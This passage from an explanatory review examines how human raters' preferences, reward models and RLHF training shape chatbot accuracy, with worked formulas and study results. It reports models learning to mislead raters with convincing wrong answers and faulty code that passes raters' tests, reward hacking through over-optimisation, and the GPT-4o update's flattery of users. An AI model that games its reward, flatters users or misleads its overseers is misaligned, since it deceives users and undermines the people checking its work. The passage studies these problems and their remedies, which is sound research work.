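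People's ratings partly reflected their stated priorities. Participants who gave a quality more weight tended to favour models that others perceived as strong on it. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also rewarded length less.

Li and colleagues found that the effect of style depends on the question. When users wanted advice, voters most favoured answers that were informative, long and well formatted. On knowledge questions, they most favoured answers without severe errors, and length was the second strongest preference.

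Chatbot Arena's operators publish a ranking with "style control", which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B + w × difference in style)

The weight w captures the average advantage that voters give to longer or more heavily formatted answers, so less of it ends up in the chatbots' scores. Of the style features measured, length had the largest effect. But the correction can also take credit away from a thorough answer that needed the extra words.

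Citations can mislead raters in a similar way. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of votes between chatbots that search the web, found that people favoured answers with more citations even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. Voters may take the links as evidence of accuracy without opening them. WebGPT's instructions guarded against this by asking raters to judge whether the references supported the answer.

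### Falsehoods and admissions of ignorance

People sometimes choose an answer they know is false. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed American crowdworkers two ChatGPT replies to a question about an event too recent for it to know about. One reply acknowledged that ChatGPT might not know, and the other was confident but false. The instructions explained that one reply was false, and participants chose the one they preferred.

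In one experiment, 80 people each judged five pairs of replies, one honest and one false, and chose the falsehood in 273 of 400 cases. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those choices would score the falsehood ln(273/127), or 0.77, above the honest reply. After each choice, participants had to say whether a sentence in the reply they had chosen was true. Those who had chosen the falsehood answered correctly 85% of the time, so confusion about the facts cannot explain most choices of the falsehood.

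Participants' later statements don't fit their choices. They rated the importance of accurate information at 4.8 out of 5, and that of providing information "even if it is incorrect" at 1.25. They may have chosen the reply that looked more like an answer, without meaning they would want to rely on it.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the 68% figure. In the breakdown by education, nearly all the choices of the falsehood came from people with a bachelor's degree. The other participants, only about 11 people, chose the honest reply in 46 of 54 cases. The totals in that breakdown also don't quite match the 400 choices. In a separate experiment, 71 people preferred the falsehood at a similar rate, in 247 of 355 choices. The text and the statistical test both count those 247 as choices of the falsehood, but the table of results by gender lists them under the honest reply.

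Other studies suggest that people dislike answers that admit limits, though with less extreme results. Li and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters clearly disliked such admissions, and refusals lowered ratings in Hosking and colleagues' study and in the PRISM data. People are often right to dislike refusals, because a chatbot that declines a reasonable request has failed to help. But an honest "I don't know" can look much like a refusal to a rater, even though it may be the best answer a chatbot can give when it lacks the information.

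### Severe and minor errors

How much an error matters to voters depends on how serious it is. Li and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo to find errors in the answers and sort them by severity, then estimated how often an answer would win if it had fewer errors of one kind and was otherwise equal.

| Advantage | Chance of winning, human voters | Chance of winning, GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
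| Fewer moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Fewer minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

Human voters favoured answers with fewer severe errors, but smaller errors made almost no difference to their choices. This may be reasonable, especially when the answer with the minor error is more useful. But a false date in an otherwise excellent history could barely affect whether voters choose it, so training on their choices would do little to correct such errors.

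GPT-4-Turbo looks more sensitive to errors than the human voters, but the test favours it. It had identified the errors itself, so it was unlikely to miss them when judging the answers. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed that 85.1% of the errors it had found were real. They judged that it had caught every error in 90% of answers.

### Clinicians' choices

Expert raters should spot factual errors more easily than non-experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) had more than 700 clinicians in at least 28 countries make 26,804 comparisons between medical answers. The clinicians did not know which of 13 models had written each answer. In 5,168 of the comparisons, the same clinician also scored both answers from −2 to 2 on criteria including accuracy and harmlessness.

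| Score of the chosen answer against the rejected one | Accuracy | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 61.0% | 54.0% |
| Equal | 36.9% | 42.0% |
| Lower | 2.1% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' choices are a poor guide to safety, but their figures also support a more favourable reading. When clinicians saw a difference in accuracy, they chose the answer they considered more accurate 97% of the time. In more than a third of comparisons they saw no difference, so they had to choose on some other basis.

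The 97% probably overstates how well the choices matched factual accuracy. A clinician who missed an error would have missed it in both the scores and the choice. The clinicians' scores may also reflect which answer they already preferred, as with the crowdworkers who found imaginary errors in misplaced answers.

The researchers also measured how well different features explained the choices, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and higher values mean a better fit. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness scored 0.588. All the features combined scored 0.731, far less than the sum of the two groups' scores, so much of what they explain overlaps. Completeness is also partly a matter of substance, since a medical answer is worse if it omits a warning sign.

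In this study, clinicians gave failing accuracy scores to 49.6% of longer answers and 24.1% of shorter ones, yet the answers they chose were systematically longer than those they rejected. Difficult cases may lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, but a rater who treated length as a sign of careful work would still often have been misled.

A model can also rank highly while giving many harmful answers. GPT-OSS 120B, which clinicians ranked first, received failing harmlessness scores 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the second-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the models answered different sets of questions, so we can't tell from these rates which is safer.

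### Which studies measured the truth

These studies differ in how they decided whether an answer was true, and some did not need to decide.

| Study | Subject of the answers | Who judged what was true |
|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | News summaries, product descriptions, how-to guides | Crowdworkers, with a sample checked by the researchers |
| Sharma and colleagues, analysis of comparisons | General requests to a chatbot | GPT-4 |
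| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Claims by users about facts, morals and themselves | An AI model |
| Li and colleagues | General requests on Chatbot Arena | GPT-4-Turbo, with a sample checked by the researchers |
| Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues | Recent events | The researchers, who told participants |
| Elhassan and colleagues | Medicine | The clinician making the choice |
| Chen and colleagues | Open conversations, values and controversial topics | Nobody |
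| Cheng and colleagues | Users' conduct | The experiments concerned conduct, not facts |

The evidence on confident wording, medical answers and admissions of ignorance bears most directly on factual accuracy. The PRISM ratings show that people like longer answers, but not that this preference led them to choose false ones. In studies where an AI model judged accuracy, a plausible error that both the model and the voters missed would have counted as accurate, so those studies could underestimate how often people choose false answers.

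### The cost of checking

Style is easier to judge than accuracy, which helps explain most of these results. Anyone can see at a glance that an answer is long, tidy and confident, but WebGPT's raters took about ten minutes per comparison even with the quotations already on the screen.

A small amount of checking may not be enough to outweigh style. Suppose a share of raters, c, look up the Great Wall and all choose the correct answer B. Of the raters who don't check, 70% choose A because it sounds better. The share choosing A is then:

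0.7 × (1 − c)

If one rater in seven checks, A still wins 60% of comparisons, the same as the original three-to-two split. B wins a majority only if more than 29% of raters check. If 90% of those who don't check prefer A's style, that threshold rises to 44%.

When neither answer is better in style, even a few raters who check the facts will shift the overall preference towards the accurate one. Checking is therefore most valuable when the false answer is more attractive, which is also when raters have the least reason to doubt it.

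In Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' experiments, people chose falsehoods even though the instructions had told them which reply was false, so the effort of checking can't explain their choices. They needed a reason to value an honest admission more than a confident answer.

### Expertise, time and instructions

The clinicians' results suggest that expertise helps, because people with medical training can recognise errors without looking everything up. But no laypeople judged the same answers, so the study can't show how much difference the training made. The MultiPref data directly compares experts with crowdworkers. The two groups sometimes preferred opposite answers, but the data doesn't show which group was right about the facts.

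Making people responsible for accuracy had mixed effects in Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' study. In another pair of experiments, participants chose between an ordinary ChatGPT answer and a version that marked true sentences in bold and crossed out false ones. When they had no further task, they chose the unmarked version 60% of the time. Other participants, who after choosing had to judge whether a sentence was true and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong, chose the unmarked version 51% of the time.

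The same follow-up question made almost no difference when people chose between a falsehood and an admission of ignorance. They chose the falsehood 70% of the time without the question and 68% with it. Having to check a claim seems to have made the markings more useful, but it did not give people a better answer to choose when the only honest option was "I don't know".

Evidence on how instructions affect raters' choices is mostly indirect. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a knowledgeable, trained group of raters would partly reduce the influence of first impressions, but they did not test this. The weak preference for agreement in Community Alignment could be due to its instructions, but its raters, questions and answers also differed from those in the other datasets. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give similar raters the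 same pairs of answers under different instructions and check the facts independently.

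## What training on the reward does to accuracy

Two steps can amplify raters' small preference for a false answer before it reaches users. The reward model may score the false answer further above the true one than raters' choices justify, and training can then turn a modest difference in scores into near certainty that the chatbot will give the false answer. The same steps can amplify a preference for the true answer.

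### Where reward models depart from raters

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested whether reward models' scores match people's preferences about five features of chatbot answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, producing two versions that differed mainly in that feature. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores from four public reward models.

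The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Averaged over the five features, people were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a strong reward model tended to score that version higher (+0.36).

Weak patterns in the training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn from such a pattern to reward jargon itself, although the answers containing it may have won for other reasons. The training data also included some judgments by GPT-4, so human raters may not be responsible for the whole gap.

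The reward models exaggerated only some of people's preferences. They favoured lists about as often as people did, and favoured flattering answers about as often or slightly less. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, which matters for developers who replace raters with AI judges.

These pairs differed in style, so they don't show whether reward models detect false claims. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests this more directly. Its chat section has 183 pairs, each with a correct answer and a copy with factual errors inserted, and people checked both versions. For the Great Wall question, a pair would be answer B and a copy with the answer changed to yes. The wording is otherwise so similar that a reward model can't use length or tone to pick the correct version.

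*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that the best reward models of the time had particular trouble with its factuality, mathematics and instruction-following questions, and that scores were much lower than on the first RewardBench. Part of that drop is due to the format. Most of the 1,865 cases pair one good answer with three bad ones, according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), so guessing scores 25% on these, compared with 50% on a test made of pairs. JudgeBench, another test still in use in 2026, has 620 pairs and puts more weight on factual and logical correctness than on people's tastes, according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

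Reward models do worse when the user has suggested a wrong answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took factual questions from sources such as TruthfulQA and added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, public reward models scored the endorsements higher on average than the corrections. The scores may partly reflect how well the model followed each instruction.

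### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to a question, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. WebGPT's best version chose from 64 answers.

Suppose the chatbot gives the false answer A half the time and the correct answer B half the time, and the reward model scores A 0.405 higher, as it would after learning from the three-to-two split. The user gets B only if all n answers are B, so the chance of getting A is:

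1 − 0.5ⁿ

This is 75% with two answers, 94% with four and over 99.99% with 16. The size of A's lead makes no difference, even if it is only 0.001, because selection depends only on which answer scores higher.

Selection can also make the chatbot's rare errors more frequent. If the chatbot gives wrong answer A 1% of the time and A has a higher reward than its other answers, picking the best of 64 answers selects A 47% of the time.

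### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself, and the KL penalty limits how far it moves. The standard measure of this change is Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained chatbot's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. If a chatbot starts with an even split between answers A and B, moving to 60% A gives a KL divergence of 0.02, and moving to 98% A gives about 0.6.

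Training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

β is the strength of the penalty. (Shapira and colleagues define β the other way round, so that a larger value means more pressure to raise the reward.) The best possible result has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we call these probabilities the target, the quantity above can be rewritten as β log Z minus β times the chatbot's KL divergence from the target. The first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the quantity is highest when the chatbot matches the target exactly.

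For two answers, Z cancels out:

new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

A lead of 0.405 is the natural logarithm of 1.5, so the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 at β = 1. At β = 0.1, they grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

| Chance of the false answer A before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
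| 10% | 14% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |

With equal starting odds and β = 1, the chatbot gives the wrong answer, "yes", exactly as often as raters chose it. With a weaker penalty (a smaller β) and the same three-to-two split among raters, it almost always says yes. The rows below show how much the chatbot's earlier knowledge limits this effect. If the reference model almost always says no, moderate training barely changes that.

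Only the ratio of the score gap to the penalty β matters. Doubling the gap in the reward model therefore has the same effect as halving β, which is how the two stages of exaggeration combine.

In practice, training only approximates this formula. Developers commonly use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the chatbot in many small steps. As with a reward model, a step that makes answer A more likely can also affect answers to other questions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT's KL penalty applied to each token separately, and that training on the reward made the model worse at some standard language tests. Mixing in some of the original pre-training text reversed more of this decline than a stronger KL penalty did, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation.

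### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula but skips the reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives:

r = β log(new probability / reference probability) + β log Z

The last term is the same for both answers to a question, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. The developer can then put the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the chatbot directly on raters' choices:

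loss = −log σ(β × [change in log probability of the chosen answer − change in log probability of the rejected answer])

If the developer keeps all five choices about the Great Wall, the loss is lowest when β times the change in A's log odds from the reference model equals 0.405. This gives the same percentages as the table above.

If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, DPO training pushes the probability of A towards 1 until the developer stops it, whatever the value of β. A reward model's scores can also grow without limit, but the KL penalty still limits how far the chatbot follows any given score, a safeguard that DPO lacks.

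### Over-optimisation

A reward model's errors matter more as training pushes harder for high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgments. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a chatbot for the smaller models' scores. The gold reward rose at first, then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept climbing.

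The curves followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be numbers that depend on the reward model:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b × log d)

For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at distance d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per question, then checked that it held with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

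Random error alone would not cause the decline. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and quality and error follow bell curves with the same spread. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better than average, with the other point due to luck. Choosing higher-scoring answers still improves quality, but by less than the scores rise. Quality falls when the errors are larger or more systematic among the highest-scoring answers, for example because the reward model learned to favor longer answers and the chatbot has begun to ramble.

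In these experiments, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not produce a higher gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

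More recent work asks how much additional comparisons help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement, which grows roughly in proportion to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence from the reference model that the developer allows. Raising K stops helping once it exceeds roughly log M, so a developer with more comparisons can benefit from a larger K. But additional comparisons soon add little. If the peak benefit were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

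Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with choices made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those choices. For the smallest model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, though a plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0%. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the choices. The researchers have not yet tested the formula with human raters, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot.

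All these studies measure quality with another model's judgments, so none directly measures factual accuracy. If the gold model favoured answer A, giving A more often would count as an improvement. Collecting more comparisons helps a reward model predict raters' choices better, which reduces the errors these studies measure, but it can't fix an error that raters share.

### How agreement with users grows

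Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose p is the chance that the reference model endorses it. With β as the penalty's strength, the ideal KL-penalised training changes that chance by:

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the average over its other answers. Endorsement becomes more common when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the reference model almost never endorses the belief, p is near zero, so a moderate difference in reward has little effect.

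When the penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards of true and false answers is enough to predict whether training will make a chatbot more or less accurate. When it is weak, a few false answers with very high rewards can reverse the result. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are true, and each has a reward of 1. Of the false answers, 95% have a reward of 0 and 5% are so well written that they have a reward of 3, so false answers average 0.15. With a stronger penalty (β = 1), training reduces the share of false answers from 50% to 42%, and a developer who tested only this setting would conclude that the reward favours true answers. At β = 0.5, training raises the share to 74%, and nearly all of these false answers are the well-written ones.

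The researchers also related the average reward to raters' choices. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices, endorsing answers get a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the average log odds of choosing endorsement over correction are above zero. Raters can therefore favour endorsement in most comparisons and still produce a higher average reward for corrections. Suppose 60% of raters choose the endorsing answer in each of nine comparisons, but 99% choose the correction in a tenth comparison. The average log odds are then (9 × 0.405 − 4.595)/10, or about −0.09, because the one error that almost all raters catch outweighs the nine that most of them miss.

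In practice, whether selecting for reward made a model endorse users' errors more or less often depended on the question. Shapira and colleagues split the questions into a first set, where answers endorsing the error had a higher average reward than corrections, and a second set, where corrections had the higher average. When they used best-of-n selection with an ordinary fine-tuned model, increasing n led to more endorsements on the first set and fewer on the second. A version trained with PPO also endorsed errors more often overall than the version without it. Every question in this test included a mistaken suggestion, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would mislead users in ordinary conversations.

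### Answers that convince raters

Models can win approval for false answers in ways other than sycophancy. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write short programs. For the questions, each model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers knew the correct results, so they could compare approval with accuracy.

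Thirty-five experienced readers were hired to judge the answers to the questions, and ten students with programming experience were hired to judge the code. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Correct judgments earned higher pay.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
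|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in those columns came from more convincing mistakes. The trained models produced more believable made-up evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

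Raters took as much care with the trained model as with the original. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The likely cause is therefore the flawed reward rather than the training method.

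The experiment used models with about seven billion parameters, and the tasks were hard for raters to check in the time allowed. Raters with more time or better tools might have caught more of the errors. For the programming tasks, the reward came from software tests chosen to imitate raters, not from a reward model. The results show that raters' approval can rise without a rise in accuracy, but not how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

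### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which was already widely used. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company believes went wrong.

OpenAI trains on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, which the company thinks probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

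A small change in the weights on reward signals can make flattery much more likely. Suppose a primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 below an honest one, and a thumbs signal scores it 1 above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.2 lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.1 higher. If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, this change raises the chance of the flattering answer from 12% to 73%. OpenAI has not published its actual weights or scores.

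OpenAI's checks before release also failed to stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

The A/B tests relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people used the product. Training had used some of the same kinds of feedback, so a model that had learned to please users was likely to do well in the tests. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was not what it wanted. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

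OpenAI's account is about sycophancy and gives no figures for factual accuracy. It also lists several possible causes, so it doesn't prove that the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem. OpenAI still considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

### Gains in truthfulness and the effect on calibration

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, people judged InstructGPT's answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Without any instruction to be truthful, the larger versions gave answers that were both truthful and informative slightly more often than GPT-3 did. The smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

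The gain was larger on tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should contain only information that the user supplied. InstructGPT added made-up information in 21% of these answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures measure faithfulness to the user's text rather than truth. InstructGPT had learned from human-written answers before training on the reward, so the comparison with GPT-3 doesn't show how much each stage contributed.

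OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this is partly why the model sometimes hedged on simple questions with a clear answer. When a question contained a false premise, the model sometimes accepted it, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of such questions in the training data.

Training can affect a chatbot's confidence separately from its accuracy. A chatbot is well calibrated if answers to which it assigns a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after later training. That training had several parts, so the decline can't be attributed to raters' choices alone.

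KL-penalised training can make a chatbot overconfident while raising its accuracy. Suppose a chatbot chooses between two answers to each question, one of which is right. It gives its more likely answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right for 70% of questions. If raters also prefer that answer by seven to three, training at β = 1 raises the probability of giving it to 84%. The chatbot is now overconfident, because the answer is still right for only 70% of questions. Its overall accuracy rises from 58% to 64%, because it more often gives the answer that is more likely to be right.

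### When accuracy rises and when it falls

Training on the reward raises accuracy on questions where true answers score higher than false ones and lowers it where false answers score higher, provided the highest-scoring answers follow the same pattern. The overall effect depends on the mix of questions and on what the chatbot had already learned before this training.

Suppose the reward model predicts raters' choices perfectly. On 80% of questions it scores the true answer 1 higher than the false one, and on the other 20%, which involve popular errors, it scores the false answer 0.405 higher. The table compares a chatbot that starts out right half the time on both kinds of question with one that starts out right 90% of the time.

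| Starting accuracy | Questions | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | All | 50% | 66% | 80% |
| 50% | Popular errors only | 50% | 40% | 2% |
| 90% | All | 90% | 94% | 83% |
| 90% | Popular errors only | 90% | 86% | 14% |

The weaker chatbot becomes more accurate overall, even though it learns to repeat popular errors. The stronger one improves when the penalty keeps training gentle, but ends up less accurate than it started when the penalty is weak. It was already so accurate on ordinary questions that small gains there couldn't make up for what it lost on questions with popular wrong answers.

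These numbers are invented, and training doesn't always favor popular errors. InstructGPT's larger versions improved on a test of questions that invite such errors, so at least some combinations of raters, instructions and training make a chatbot less likely to repeat them. But a developer who looks only at overall accuracy could miss a sharp decline on the questions where users most need correcting. Testing those questions separately, at several strengths of the KL penalty, would show where further training starts to make the answers less accurate.

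## Ways to make the reward follow accuracy

A reward based only on raters' overall choices favours a false answer whenever the raters do. To change that, developers can score accuracy separately, give raters more help, check each claim against evidence or reward the chatbot for admitting that it doesn't know. Each remedy relies on a person, a search engine or another model to tell true answers from false ones, and their mistakes carry over into the reward.

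### A separate accuracy score

A developer can score accuracy on its own and add it to the usual preference score, multiplied by a weight, w:

reward = preference score + w × accuracy score

In the Great Wall example, the reward model scores the false answer A 0.405 above the correct answer B. If B gets an accuracy score of 1 and A gets 0, B has the higher combined reward only when w is greater than 0.405. The table shows what KL-penalised training would do with β = 0.1, starting from a chatbot that gives each answer half the time.

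| Weight on accuracy | Which answer leads | Chance of the false answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A by 0.405 | 98% |
| 0.3 | A by 0.105 | 74% |
| 0.5 | B by 0.095 | 28% |
| 1 | B by 0.595 | 0.3% |

A weight of 0.3 narrows A's lead by three-quarters, but the chatbot still gives the false answer most of the time. A weight that works for this question can also be too small for another. If raters liked a false answer enough to give it a lead of 2, w would have to be above 2. And if retraining the reward model doubled the gaps between scores, the same weight would have half the effect.

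The developer can give the lowest reward to any answer that scores below a threshold on an accuracy check, then rank the rest by preference. Style then can't make up for an error that the check detects, but the check must be very reliable. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers, eight of them false, and the check independently passes each false answer 20% of the time. The probability that at least one false answer passes is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. If raters prefer the style of the false answers, the user will then receive one of them.

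Too much weight on accuracy causes the opposite problem, as Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. They trained a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters at Meta, using this reward:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that web evidence supports. The first term is close to precision, the share of claims that are supported. The second rewards detail, and the third uses an AI judge to compare the answer's overall quality with the original model's. The researchers tried several weights and tested each version on six sets of questions that call for long answers.

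| λ (detail) | μ (quality) | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Without the quality term, the trained model made far fewer unsupported claims but lost most comparisons with the original, partly because it added true statements that had little to do with the question. Putting a small weight on quality fixed this and lowered precision by less than two points. Raising the weight on detail to 0.1 brought the problem back. GPT-4o judged the comparisons and software checked the claims, so people still need to check these results.

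A term in the reward affects training only when it differs between answers, so the size of its weight can be misleading. *FARCA* (2026) adds together a score of 1 or −1 for following the required format, a score of 1 or −1 for whether the final answer is correct, and a score for how well evidence supports the reasoning. The format and correctness scores have the same range, but once the chatbot always follows the format, the format score is the same for every answer and no longer affects which one gets the higher reward.

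### Experts, critics and search

A developer can also keep the ordinary comparison and make raters better at spotting errors. Hiring experts is the most direct way. The clinicians' choices between medical answers suggest that this helps, but experts are expensive. If a doctor earning $180 an hour spent ten minutes on each comparison, as WebGPT's raters did, 10,000 comparisons would cost $300,000.

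AI critics, which point out flaws in another model's answer, are a cheaper way to help raters. OpenAI tested one, CriticGPT, in 2024. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critic can also invent problems, so raters have to check its objections as well as the answer.

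Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried combining AI and human judgments in fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, which careful raters had already labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and reasoned to a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with it.

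When confidence was above 62%, they kept the AI's verdict. Otherwise they used the majority verdict of crowdworkers.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers' majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with crowdworkers on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with crowdworkers who also saw its evidence | 91.3% |

The last method made about 30% fewer errors than the AI alone, although people judged only 280 of the sentences. The AI was right on 60.5% of those, compared with 71.3% for crowdworkers without help and 84.5% for crowdworkers who saw the search results and quotations. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be smaller.

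Showing raters more of the AI's work did not always help. When the AI was right, seeing its reasoning and verdict along with the evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 86%. When it was wrong, the same display made them significantly less accurate than raters with no help, which suggests they relied on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy less when the AI was right, to 79.3%, but did not measurably lower it when the AI was wrong. In the Great Wall example, a quotation about the wall's width would let raters reach their own conclusion, while a confident wrong verdict could push them towards answer A.

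WebGPT's researchers had suggested debate as a remedy for one-sided evidence. Jain and colleagues tried a simple version that showed raters one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance but didn't make raters more accurate.

Assistance also helped less as raters gained experience. In a later round, individual raters working without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. Combining their verdicts with the AI's was still more accurate than using the AI alone, but showing them evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether the assistance still helps.

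*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested similar ideas on 3,957 items, including factual questions, biased answers and unsafe actions by AI agents. Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, was right on 65.3% of the items and groups of three raters on 62.5%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so always knowing which of the two to trust would give 78.0% accuracy. None of the methods tested came close to this on average. Even when Shi and colleagues picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

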